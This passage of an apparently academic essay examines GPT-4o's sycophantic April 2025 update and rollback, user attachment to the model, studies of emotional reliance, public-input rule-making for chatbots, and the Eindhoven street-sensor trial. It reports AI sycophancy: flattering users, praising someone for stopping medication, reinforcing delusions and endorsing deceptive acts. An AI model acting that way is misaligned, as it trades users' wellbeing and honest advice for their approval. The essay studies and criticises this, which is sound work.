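GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT from May 2024, changed in a similar way. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of honesty or their own good. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users shared screenshots, including one in which ChatGPT applauded someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

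OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several improvements, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company has not published the weights and calls this an early assessment.

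OpenAI had tested the new version in several ways before releasing it. Offline tests, which use prepared questions and no real users, generally looked good, but none of those used in the release decision measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test in which a small number of real users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.

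Expert testers inside the company had also talked to the model. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about the model's tone and style, but several reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Like the Dutch care workers with their sensors, they were uneasy before they could say what was wrong. OpenAI weighed their unease against good test results and satisfied users, and gave more weight to the users' satisfaction, a decision it later called wrong.

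OpenAI watched early reactions for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was the kind of small first stage that advocates of gradual introduction recommend, but its result was misleading. A larger test would have produced the same result with more confidence, because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the replies, and they did. Publicity may have helped expose the problem that the test missed. People who enjoy praise for their own plans can be alarmed to see a stranger's bad plan praised the same way, and users in a private A/B test don't see each other's conversations.

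In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's dealings with ChatGPT develop over time. It then promised several changes:

- Problems of behaviour, such as sycophancy and deception, can now block a release, even when the A/B test looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review before release.
- Some users can volunteer to try a version early and comment on it directly.
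- Expert testers' impressions count for more.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and describes their known limitations.

Most of what OpenAI learned was about facts and procedure. Its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had broken its own standard. But its idea of safety did widen. Until then, the tests that could stop a release had dealt mainly with people who meant harm, and personality had been closer to a matter of taste. Now OpenAI also treated excessive agreeableness as a possible danger to ordinary users, much as a driverless car that never hits anyone can still endanger a city by blocking fire engines. OpenAI connected this to people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier.

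Critics doubted that OpenAI had understood the problem. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called the company's first explanation "paper thin" and noted that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions before April, so restoring the earlier version could not have fixed that. In July, prompted by newspaper reports about such users, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) set out to compare OpenAI's public statements with its actions.

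### Why users wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It had trained the new model to flatter users less, and reported that sycophantic replies to questions designed to provoke them fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. Many users found GPT-5 cold and curt. Some wrote about GPT-4o as a friend who had died, and others had lost a tool they relied on for writing or work.

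Altman promised within a day to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and they had it within a week. He conceded that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw a model people depended on, and OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to a relative's suicide.

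OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by pointing out that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. This figure understates demand, because only subscribers could choose the model. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1 percent was several hundred thousand people.

Lai (2026), in "Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human", analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built the model into their working routines, and others felt attached to it as a companion. Lai found that being denied a choice turned private complaints into a shared protest about users' rights. The posts came from people upset enough to write them, so they show what the protesters cared about but tell us very little about how many users agreed.

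Users' attachment to GPT-4o may have been a product of flattery. Over fifteen months, the model had shaped the tastes by which they then judged GPT-5. Carroll and colleagues described this problem in their example of Bob and his conspiracy theories. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on making AI act in accordance with human values, and concluded that this is an ongoing process between people and machines. They also observe that AI systems may influence how those values develop. If so, users' answers about which model they like best partly reflect the previous model's influence on them.

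But the protesters had more experience of GPT-4o than anyone at OpenAI, and some could explain what it did for them. A lonely person who is glad of a warm reply at night is not obviously mistaken. Protests within hours of the change are weak evidence, since nobody knew GPT-5 well yet. Subscribers who still chose GPT-4o after having both models for six months provide better evidence, though habit could also explain their choice.

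The wish for continuity is easier to defend than the wish for flattery, because people can reasonably want notice before a company removes something they depend on, whatever they use it for. OpenAI partly accepted this when it promised to give notice in future. In November 2025 its competitor Anthropic committed to preserving every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some users value particular models. These commitments may be the start of a shared standard. The concern predates chatbots. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its recipe with one that had won taste tests, then brought the old one back after 79 days because customers were angry.

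The two episodes also show Collingridge's dilemma in software. In April OpenAI could restore the old version within a day, and few people objected because nobody had grown used to a model that was four days old. By August people had been using GPT-4o for more than a year. OpenAI could still switch models overnight, but it could not undo the habits people had formed, and people form these habits sooner when a model is more useful and agreeable.

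### Studies of flattery and emotional reliance

OpenAI had begun to study dependence before the April update. In March 2025 Phang, Lampe and colleagues published *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. OpenAI later acknowledged that its work on emotional reliance had not yet been part of its release decisions.

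*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a related trial, run with the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than open-ended ones. Talking by voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with typing, but this advantage faded among people who used voice a lot.

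People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. Newspapers mostly reported this finding, but the trial supports it less well than its other findings. The researchers randomly assigned the voices and topics, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether they would have been better off without it.

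Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than human advisers did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that was more willing to disagree. Those who got the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

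If a company ran this experiment as an A/B test and recorded only ratings and return visits, it would release the sycophantic model. The experiment measured users' intentions soon after a conversation, so it is unknown how many friendships suffered. It is fairly clear that users' approval can't reveal such harm, since much of it falls on the other person in the quarrel, who never sees the chat.

Users' approval may change once they have acted on advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave the riskier conversations a thumbs-up more often than others. But they gave a thumbs-up less often when they had apparently acted on Claude's judgement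 about what they should value or do, and some said they regretted it. Users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversations favourably.

Those regretful users had learned something about what they valued, as Dewey described. The users with false beliefs had not, because nothing had yet shown them their mistake. The regretful cases are few, and researchers could see them only when a user came back and told the chatbot what had happened. Still, they suggest that a rating collected a month later would be more useful than one collected immediately.

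In October 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so even a small percentage of them was a large number of people. OpenAI estimated that month that 0.15 percent, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, half a year after it had admitted the gap.

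### What OpenAI could monitor, reverse and judge

Mollen argues that developers of language models need research in real settings even more than other engineers do. The models are too large for anyone to see how they work. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion. Larger models may also acquire abilities that smaller ones lacked. Researchers dispute whether these abilities appear suddenly, but Mollen's argument requires only that nobody can list them all beforehand. Using models in real settings can show how they perform there, which of them suits a particular institution, what rules its staff need, and what social effects build up over time.

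OpenAI could not have learned from a benchmark that people would talk to ChatGPT about their marriages and their grief. Van de Poel argues, and Mollen repeats, that learning through trials does limited harm because trials are small and closely watched. The A/B test in April fit that description but missed the problem, and OpenAI learned about it from a version it had already released to everyone.

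Mollen judges such research by the same four medical principles that van de Poel used for the sixteen conditions. One is the duty to avoid harm, and Mollen worries that researchers in an open setting cannot tell whom they have harmed, and so cannot compensate them. OpenAI's rollback was fast and reversed the technical change about as well as van de Poel could ask, but the company could not take back advice that people had already followed. Mollen also doubts that developers can easily correct one particular fault in a language model. The rollback was indeed imprecise, because it removed the update's other improvements along with the flattery.

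The duty to do good raises the question of who decides what to study. Mollen argues that commercial interests increasingly determine what researchers study as AI research moves from universities to companies. OpenAI monitored ratings, comparisons and usage, which all help it to sell subscriptions. Measuring users' loneliness, or their willingness to apologise to a friend, took separate studies. OpenAI also did poorly at respecting users' autonomy, since it did not announce the April update in advance and most users did not know that anything had changed.

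Mollen worries that it is unjust for the public to bear the risks while companies keep the knowledge, which outsiders can't easily check. OpenAI published a frank account of its mistake, but readers have to trust its description of the A/B test results. The rules on research are also uneven. The trial with 981 participants went through an ethics board because university scientists need such approval, but OpenAI needed none when it changed ChatGPT for 500 million people a month later.

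OpenAI also judged its own results. In April it overruled its expert testers because users were happy, in August it gave in to unhappy users, and in February it decided there were too few of them to matter. Each decision may have been reasonable, but OpenAI had no agreed standard for when to give users what they wanted and when to protect them from it.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was bringing in four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. These organisations can check whether a model behaves as OpenAI intends, but users, their families and the people they quarrel with would have to help answer whether people are better off for having a chatbot that behaves that way.

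## Rules for chatbots written with public input

OpenAI and Anthropic have each asked about a thousand members of the public how a chatbot should behave. Both used the answers to write or revise rules that anyone can read and criticise. But neither has had these people use a chatbot that followed the rules and then asked them, some months later, what they would change.

### How written principles train a model

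In ordinary preference training, people compare pairs of answers. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers described a variant called Constitutional AI, in which a language model makes many of these comparisons. The model reads both answers and a principle from a written list, known as a constitution, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. One principle is "Choose the response that is most respectful". The developer then trains the chatbot on these choices much as it would on people's choices.

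For the user who wants to leave a steady job to sell hand-painted umbrellas, a principle about honesty would favour the candid answer, while one about friendliness might favour the flattering one.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters. But a principle that is easy to read may still have little influence on the model. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained on such a list, or constitution, follows any particular principle in it.

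### Rules from a thousand Americans

Anthropic wrote its first constitution itself, borrowing from sources such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation in San Francisco, to find out what rules the public would write. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because pilot studies without this filter had attracted nonsense. Participants therefore knew that chatbots existed but had not necessarily used one.

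Participants voted on Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, including "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible". Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that no constitution could fulfil, such as having the AI report crimes.

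A simple majority vote would have let a large group impose its rules on a smaller one. To prevent this, software sorted the participants by how they had voted, which produced two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was

(share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

Suppose group A has two thirds of the participants and group B the rest. If everyone in group A and 60 percent of group B support a statement, it has the support of about 87 percent of all participants but scores only 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.60. Another statement with 87 percent support in each group scores 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would become a rule.

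*Alignment as Jurisprudence* still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The score protects the smaller group but not a minority whose members are spread across both groups. If a rule harmed a tenth of each group and only those people voted against it, the rule would score 0.81 and pass.

Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution. They merged duplicate statements, because repeating an idea gives it more weight in training, and reworded the rest as instructions to the model. Participants disagreed surprisingly little. On the median statement, the shares voting for and against differed by about 75 percentage points. Some of this agreement means little because it concerns ideas too vague to dispute, such as the resulting rule that the model should choose the response with "the most good qualities".

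About half the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, on presenting all sides of a question and on serving people with disabilities. Its rules more often described what the chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Under one rule, the chatbot should choose the response that has "the least jealousy towards humans", which Anthropic's rules apparently didn't mention.

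### Two models that differed only in their rules

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. Human raters chatted with two models at once and picked the reply they preferred at each turn. The researchers turned these choices into Elo scores, the kind used to rank chess players, and set an existing Anthropic model's score at zero.

| Measure | Public's rules | Anthropic's rules |
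|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Raters' score for helpfulness | 6 | 8 |
| Raters' score for harmlessness | 0 | 22 |

The only difference in the table that is larger than chance would easily explain is in harmlessness, and even that is barely statistically significant. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 22 points means that raters preferred the model with Anthropic's rules about 53 percent of the time. (The paper's own table labels this row "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, but its text treats a higher score as better.)

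The researchers tested for social bias by asking models questions without giving enough information to answer them, then checking whether the models relied on stereotypes. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in all nine categories, with an especially large improvement for disability, which those rules mention explicitly.

The model with the public's rules also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the model with Anthropic's rules, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their views, and they seem to have got one. The model did not avoid factual questions, though. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why scientists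 accept that it was real, while the model with Anthropic's rules refused to answer.

This was a well-controlled experiment on models, because only the rules differed, but it did not test the values behind the rules. The participants gave their opinions once, and other people, paid by the hour, tried out the models. Nobody who had asked for an objective chatbot used one for a few months and then reported whether its even-handedness was useful or frustrating. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could have shown participants examples of how a model behaves, and that letting participants discuss the rules might have produced more considered views.

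### OpenAI's survey of example answers

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI showed example requests and answers to about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on which reasonable people might disagree. One, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, was for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their ranking.

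To compare these judgements with its Model Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. The figure probably counts pairs of answers, in which case ranking at random would have produced 50 percent agreement. The model had already been trained on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Spec. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

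OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. It used a language model to look for patterns and suggest new wording, and it had a researcher read the participants' explanations. The researcher recognised that people would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they were not feasible. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. The company was least willing to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec. During the review, its staff also considered dangers that participants could not see in a single answer. One persuasive political message may be harmless, but a campaign could use a rule that allows it to send a million, each written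 for one voter. People who approved of erotica had not been asked to weigh it against children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent.

These are sensible reasons for caution, but they meant that OpenAI made the final decision about what the public's answers implied. It did not show the participants the final proposals, and it admits that it may have misread their views.

Ranking real answers is closer to experience than voting on abstract rules, and many participants had probably used a chatbot before. But the survey asked about isolated answers. About three weeks before publishing it, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users discovered how attached they had become to the model. People could not have discovered this by comparing four replies. OpenAI acknowledges that its methods do not capture how people's principles change over time.

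### The Model Spec of October 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the Model Spec as a document that changes as the company learns from public feedback and from how people use its models. Seven months later, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, and the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer.

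The main reason OpenAI gave for the update, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, was that models are becoming smarter and taking more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's values in situations that their instructions do not cover. The survey and experience of use were not the main reasons it gave. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the company mentioned real-world use and feedback as sources of future improvements. OpenAI also asked the public where they disagree with the new balance, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

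Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions from before and after the reorganisation and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions and the basic order of priority among instructions stayed the same. Mowshowitz points out that the five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with hard cases. Mowshowitz also objects to treating the old sections on loving humanity and being curious as mere style.

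One new passage does look like a lesson from use, though it may not be one. It warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which fairly describes GPT-4o in April 2025. The model should consider how users might feel after thinking more deliberately. For instance, someone about to send an angry email might regret it. The model may point this out, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI's rules thus distinguish between revealed preference and reflective judgement.

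### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that rules like those from Polis are too vague to guide a chatbot and do not show when each rule applies. With support from OpenAI, they tried to collect something more specific. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor, who described values as criteria people use in choosing that are more than a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open and quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the criterion of quiet reflects a value.

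The study recruited 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose ten-year-old would not do his homework, and the third was about the weapons carried by the rioters of 6 January 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when answering their chosen question. If someone replied with a slogan, it could ask for a story from their own life. It summarized each person's answers on a "values card". One card from the conservative side of the abortion debate was about helping the girl find people with more life experience who could give her perspective.

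Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person gives up one value for another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. A value counts as wiser in a given situation if people who have learned to choose by it no longer need the old value there, perhaps because it clarifies what mattered about the old one. Whenever a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the wiser one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

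To find the wisest values, they used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. Suppose participants judge value A wiser than value B, and value C wiser than A. A simple count gives A and C one win each, but PageRank places C higher because it beat A, which had beaten B.

This method gave weight to experience in a way the other two exercises did not. In 60 of the interviews about abortion, participants mentioned having had or considered one. The value they expressed most often was "informed autonomy", which came up in about 13 of these interviews (22 percent). As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. People without the experience seem to have recognised that those who had it understood something better.

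But this is one value on one topic, and GPT-4 had written the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. The experience was also with abortion itself rather than with asking a chatbot about it. Klingefjord and colleagues note that the best values for a chatbot may differ from those for a human adviser. In 2024 they had not yet trained a model on the graph, so participants could not test this by using one.

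Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. Eighty-nine percent thought their value was in a fair place in the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two exercises on Polis for comparison, and people rated the moral graph higher on every relevant question. This supports the method's legitimacy, meaning that people affected by the rules have reason to accept them. However, people can think a process is fair and still dislike the resulting chatbot.

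### Deliberation and trials

In *What Do We Want From AI?* (2026), Nelson argues that an opinion poll shows only what people think of a new technology at the time, and their views can change quickly as they learn about it. A poll also doesn't help them understand the technology or one another. Nelson prefers deliberative methods, which give citizens time to learn, talk to their peers and work out their own priorities and reasons, and expects the resulting positions to be more stable.

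High agreement in a poll can also hide disagreement about what a value means in practice. Nelson cites a survey of more than 2,000 Americans in which over 90 percent supported freedom of speech and over 80 percent supported privacy. Almost everyone favours fairness too, but people disagree about what it means for college admissions.

By Nelson's standard, the exercises with chatbots involved little deliberation. Participants on Polis voted without debating, OpenAI's participants ranked answers alone, and those in the moral graph study read machine-written stories.

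Defenders of deliberation can still make a good case for preferring it to trials. When people argue for a rule, others, including those who lose the vote, can examine their reasons. An A/B test yields only a number, and in April 2025 OpenAI could see from its tests that users liked the new ChatGPT, but not why. Deliberation can include people who never use a chatbot but are affected by it, such as a friend whom a user asks it about after a quarrel. It can take place before anyone has grown used to the technology or been harmed by it. It also lets the public claim to have decided something, whereas people in a trial may only have reacted to what a company decided.

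The reply is that people cannot properly judge what they have not experienced. Visitors to the Moral Machine gave different answers when researchers changed the options. The Dutch care workers first thought that respect meant telling clients everything the sensors showed, and they had to try this before they found out that it did not.

In the 2023 rules, for example, the public asked for the response that is "most friendly" and also the one that is "as truthful as possible". Both sound right, so it is easy to vote for both. They conflict in the case of the umbrella seller's question, and Huang and colleagues left it to the model to resolve such conflicts. Two years later, millions of people saw from the flattering version of GPT-4o what happens when a chatbot puts friendliness ahead of truth. Someone who had seen a chatbot praise a stranger for stopping their medication might have ranked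 the two rules differently, or asked for a kind of friendliness that includes giving bad news.

Still, the participants in 2023 foresaw some of the problems with depending on a chatbot, though not how pleasant it would be to depend on one. Their rules also require the model to promote good mental health and encourage users to consult other sources. More experience with chatbots does not always lead to better rules, since people who have depended on a flattering model for a year may write rules that let it keep flattering them.

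So the two approaches work best together, and the method of Huang and colleagues already provides most of what is needed, because it produces two models that differ only in their rules. A developer could randomly assign the people who wrote the rules to use one model or the other for three months, without telling them which. The participants would then meet, compare their experiences, hear from relatives and others affected by the chatbot, and revise the rules. This would be a moral experiment like the one imagined earlier in two nursing homes.

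Nelson argues for deliberation but would probably still approve, having also written that nobody can know beforehand what goals citizens will have, and that these goals develop through trial, error and adaptation as well as negotiation. Nelson has democratic governments in mind, especially the American states, which can try different laws and answer to voters for the results. A company running the same kind of process answers to its participants only as far as it chooses to. To be accountable to them, it would have to say at the start which of their revisions it will adopt, and let them check the final wording.

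## Testing AI on people who did not choose to take part: consent, containment and European law

The thousand Americans who voted on rules for a chatbot knew that they were taking part in a study, but visitors to the Stratumseind, a street in the Dutch city of Eindhoven, had little chance of knowing that they were in one. From 2014 the city, the police and several technology companies used the street, which has about fifty pubs, snack bars and other nightspots, to test equipment for detecting fights and calming people down, without putting up a sign.

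### The trial on the Stratumseind

The city called the project a living lab, meaning a real place where organisations develop a technology among the people it is for. *Surveillance and privacy in smart cities and living labs* (Galič, 2019) describes it in detail. Galič was partly an insider, having studied the project's legal side at Tilburg University, one of the partners. Other partners included Philips, Atos, Intel and the Technical University of Eindhoven. The project belonged to a wider programme that the city ran with pub owners, property owners and breweries. They wanted less vandalism, but also more visitors who would stay longer and spend more.

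One part of the project, CityPulse, ran from 2015 to 2017. Cameras counted people and analysed how they walked, sensors measured noise and the stress in people's voices, and software sorted tweets about the street into positive, negative and neutral. If several sources suggested trouble and a person approved the alert, the system would send it to the police control room. The partners hoped the system would eventually predict fights.

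In another part, De-escalate, researchers tried to calm people with coloured and dimmed street lamps. They drew on earlier findings, for instance that slowly pulsing orange light relaxes people's breathing. City documents also mentioned using the lamps to liven up the street when it was too quiet.

The trial achieved little. CityPulse could detect a fight but not predict one, which its makers attributed partly to having too few fights to learn from. People rarely tweeted about the street. Tinus Kanters, who led the project for the city, said the lamps had no measurable effect. Incidents were falling, but so was the number of visitors, and without a similar street under ordinary lamps for comparison, nobody could tell what had caused the fall in incidents.

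Kanters told Amnesty International that the organisers had felt like cowboys at first. The city signed its contract with Philips before it had worked out its principles on privacy and data. Philips then wanted to trade in data from the lamp posts, which the city thought was against those principles. The organisers did learn something about their values, which was that they objected to a company selling data about people in a public street. But they learned it by negotiating with Philips, which they could have done without testing anything on anyone. Nobody studied what visitors thought of the trial.

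### Who the participants were

The organisers readily counted visitors as participants when they described the location's advantages. CLICKNL, a Dutch organisation for research in the creative industries, describes the nightlife public as "part of the experiment". According to Security Delta's *Stratumseind*, 15,000 people aged 14 to 30 visit each weekend, and "nowhere else are so many test subjects present every week".

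Kanters did not think the visitors needed much protection, because the sensors collected no personal data. The police received only an anonymous signal that something unusual was happening at a certain spot. Galič replied that someone who combines several datasets about a crowd can often pick out individuals. The lamps raise a concern separate from data, because a lamp that changes people's mood affects each person under it, whether or not anyone knows their name.

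Besides visitors, the trial affected bar staff, who spent whole evenings under the lamps, and people who only walked through on their way home. Galič suspected that technology of this kind might just move the trouble to another street. If so, the trial also affected people who had never been to the Stratumseind.

### The identification problem

Mollen uses Eindhoven as an example of what he calls the identification problem. Researchers can carry out many of their duties to the people they study only if they know who those people are, and in an open setting they often can't know. Earlier writers had noticed this difficulty with informed consent, but Mollen argues that it affects most of the usual duties.

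Sometimes the difficulty is conceptual, because people disagree about who counts as affected. In field trials of gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, researchers are supposed to involve the local community, but nobody agrees on where that community ends. The same question arises about the residents of the next street in Eindhoven. In other cases the difficulty is practical. Everyone would agree that Uber's test in Tempe affected Elaine Herzberg, but Uber could not have known beforehand that she would cross that road.

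How serious the problem is depends on how much control researchers have over the setting. Facebook knows which accounts it includes in an experiment. Only staff could enter the warehouse where Amazon tested a walking robot, so the company could have listed everyone involved. Dutch police who tested body cameras on a hundred officers could name the officers but not the people those officers would meet. Mollen thinks the problem is worse when researchers could identify their subjects but choose not to. Facebook could have asked users before it changed their feeds to study their emotions, so its failure to ask was different in kind from Eindhoven's.

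On a street, researchers could solve the problem by identifying everybody, for instance with face recognition, but this would have invaded visitors' privacy far more than the trial did. Kanters's main safeguard was that the city did not know who the visitors were, which is also why it could not ask for their consent.

### Which duties fail

Informed consent fails first. Even if the city had posted staff at both ends of the street, it would have run into an objection that van de Poel takes from Hansson, which is that individual consent gives everyone a veto. A patient who refuses a drug stops only their own treatment, but the lamps shine on everyone or no one. Suppose that one visitor in a thousand would refuse. The chance that none of 15,000 visitors refuses is

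0.999^15,000 ≈ 0.0000003,

or about one in three million. A city that needed everyone's consent could never run such a trial, however useful it was.

The right to withdraw fails for a similar reason. Visitors could leave the street if they knew about the experiment, but bar staff would have had to give up a shift. No one could withdraw their data either, because the city could not tell which data were theirs.

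Researchers also have to weigh risks against benefits, and Hansson distinguishes two ways of doing this. They can add up the risks and benefits for everyone together, or they can require that each person's benefit outweigh that person's risk. The second gives more protection to someone whom the police wrongly stop because the software misread the situation. This could have happened in Eindhoven, where Kanters admitted that a sensor still confused lively stag and hen parties with fights. But researchers who don't know whom they are exposing to risk cannot do either calculation properly.

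Debriefing means telling people afterwards what a study was about and correcting any false beliefs it gave them. Mollen cites the ethicists Sommers and Miller, who would let researchers skip it only when debriefing is impracticable, the deception is harmless and no reasonable person would object to having taken part. Orange lamps might meet these conditions, but sensors that monitor people's voices for stress probably would not.

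People who are vulnerable, for example because they cannot fully understand what they are part of, need extra protection. They make up a good share of the Saturday night crowd on a street of pubs that attracts 14-year-olds, and the trial included whoever happened to be there.

Compensation offered decades later can fail to reach the people harmed. Mollen gives the example of France's nuclear tests in the Algerian Sahara around 1960. When France offered to compensate victims in 2010, many had died and others were hard to find. Nomads had also made jewellery and kitchen utensils from contaminated scrap metal they collected at the test sites, so the harm reached people who had never been near an explosion.

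Not every open trial is wrong, and Mollen accepts that strong enough reasons can override a duty to research subjects. But the organisers would need a reason for each duty they fail to meet, and these reasons would have to be consistent with one another. Kanters's goal of sparing the victim of a beating a few more seconds of violence is a good reason to use cameras without asking everyone, but it does not explain why there was no sign.

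### Consent through representatives

Martin and Schinzinger, who brought the idea of experiment into engineering ethics, saw that engineers could not ask everyone for consent. They proposed that engineers instead spread the information a rational person would need to decide, in a form people can understand. A group representing many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to risk would then consent on their behalf.

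Van de Poel finds problems with both. If the effects of a technology are unknown, the information a rational person would need may not exist. It is also unclear whether the representatives must all agree. Requiring them to agree would give each one a veto, but van de Poel doubts that a majority decision is still consent.

A further difficulty in Eindhoven was that the people most likely to represent the street had different interests from its visitors. Kanters said that the pub owners agreed quickly, and that he had expected much more discussion. But pub owners gain when visitors stay longer and drink more, so they could not represent a visitor who might object to lamps that encourage this. A panel of regular visitors, bar staff and residents of nearby streets would have been closer to what Martin and Schinzinger had in mind, and could have asked whether "livening up" the street belonged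 in a safety project.

### Democratic approval

Van de Poel replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. A majority could use this power to impose unacceptable sacrifices on a few people, so his list includes safeguards meant to protect individuals, such as withdrawal and compensation.

Most of these safeguards are duties that are hard to fulfil when a city cannot identify the people affected. It can vote on a trial without knowing who will be on the street, but it cannot compensate or specially protect people it cannot find. Democratic approval therefore works best where the individual safeguards also work, and on an open street the majority's decision may be almost the only safeguard left.

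The Eindhoven trial has some legitimacy because an elected city government helped run it. But the city was also a partner hoping to gain from the project, and many visitors were too young to vote or may have lived elsewhere. An elected city government also doesn't necessarily consult its residents. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, reports that the Dutch data protection authority examined smart-city projects in twelve municipalities and found that they did not involve citizens enough.

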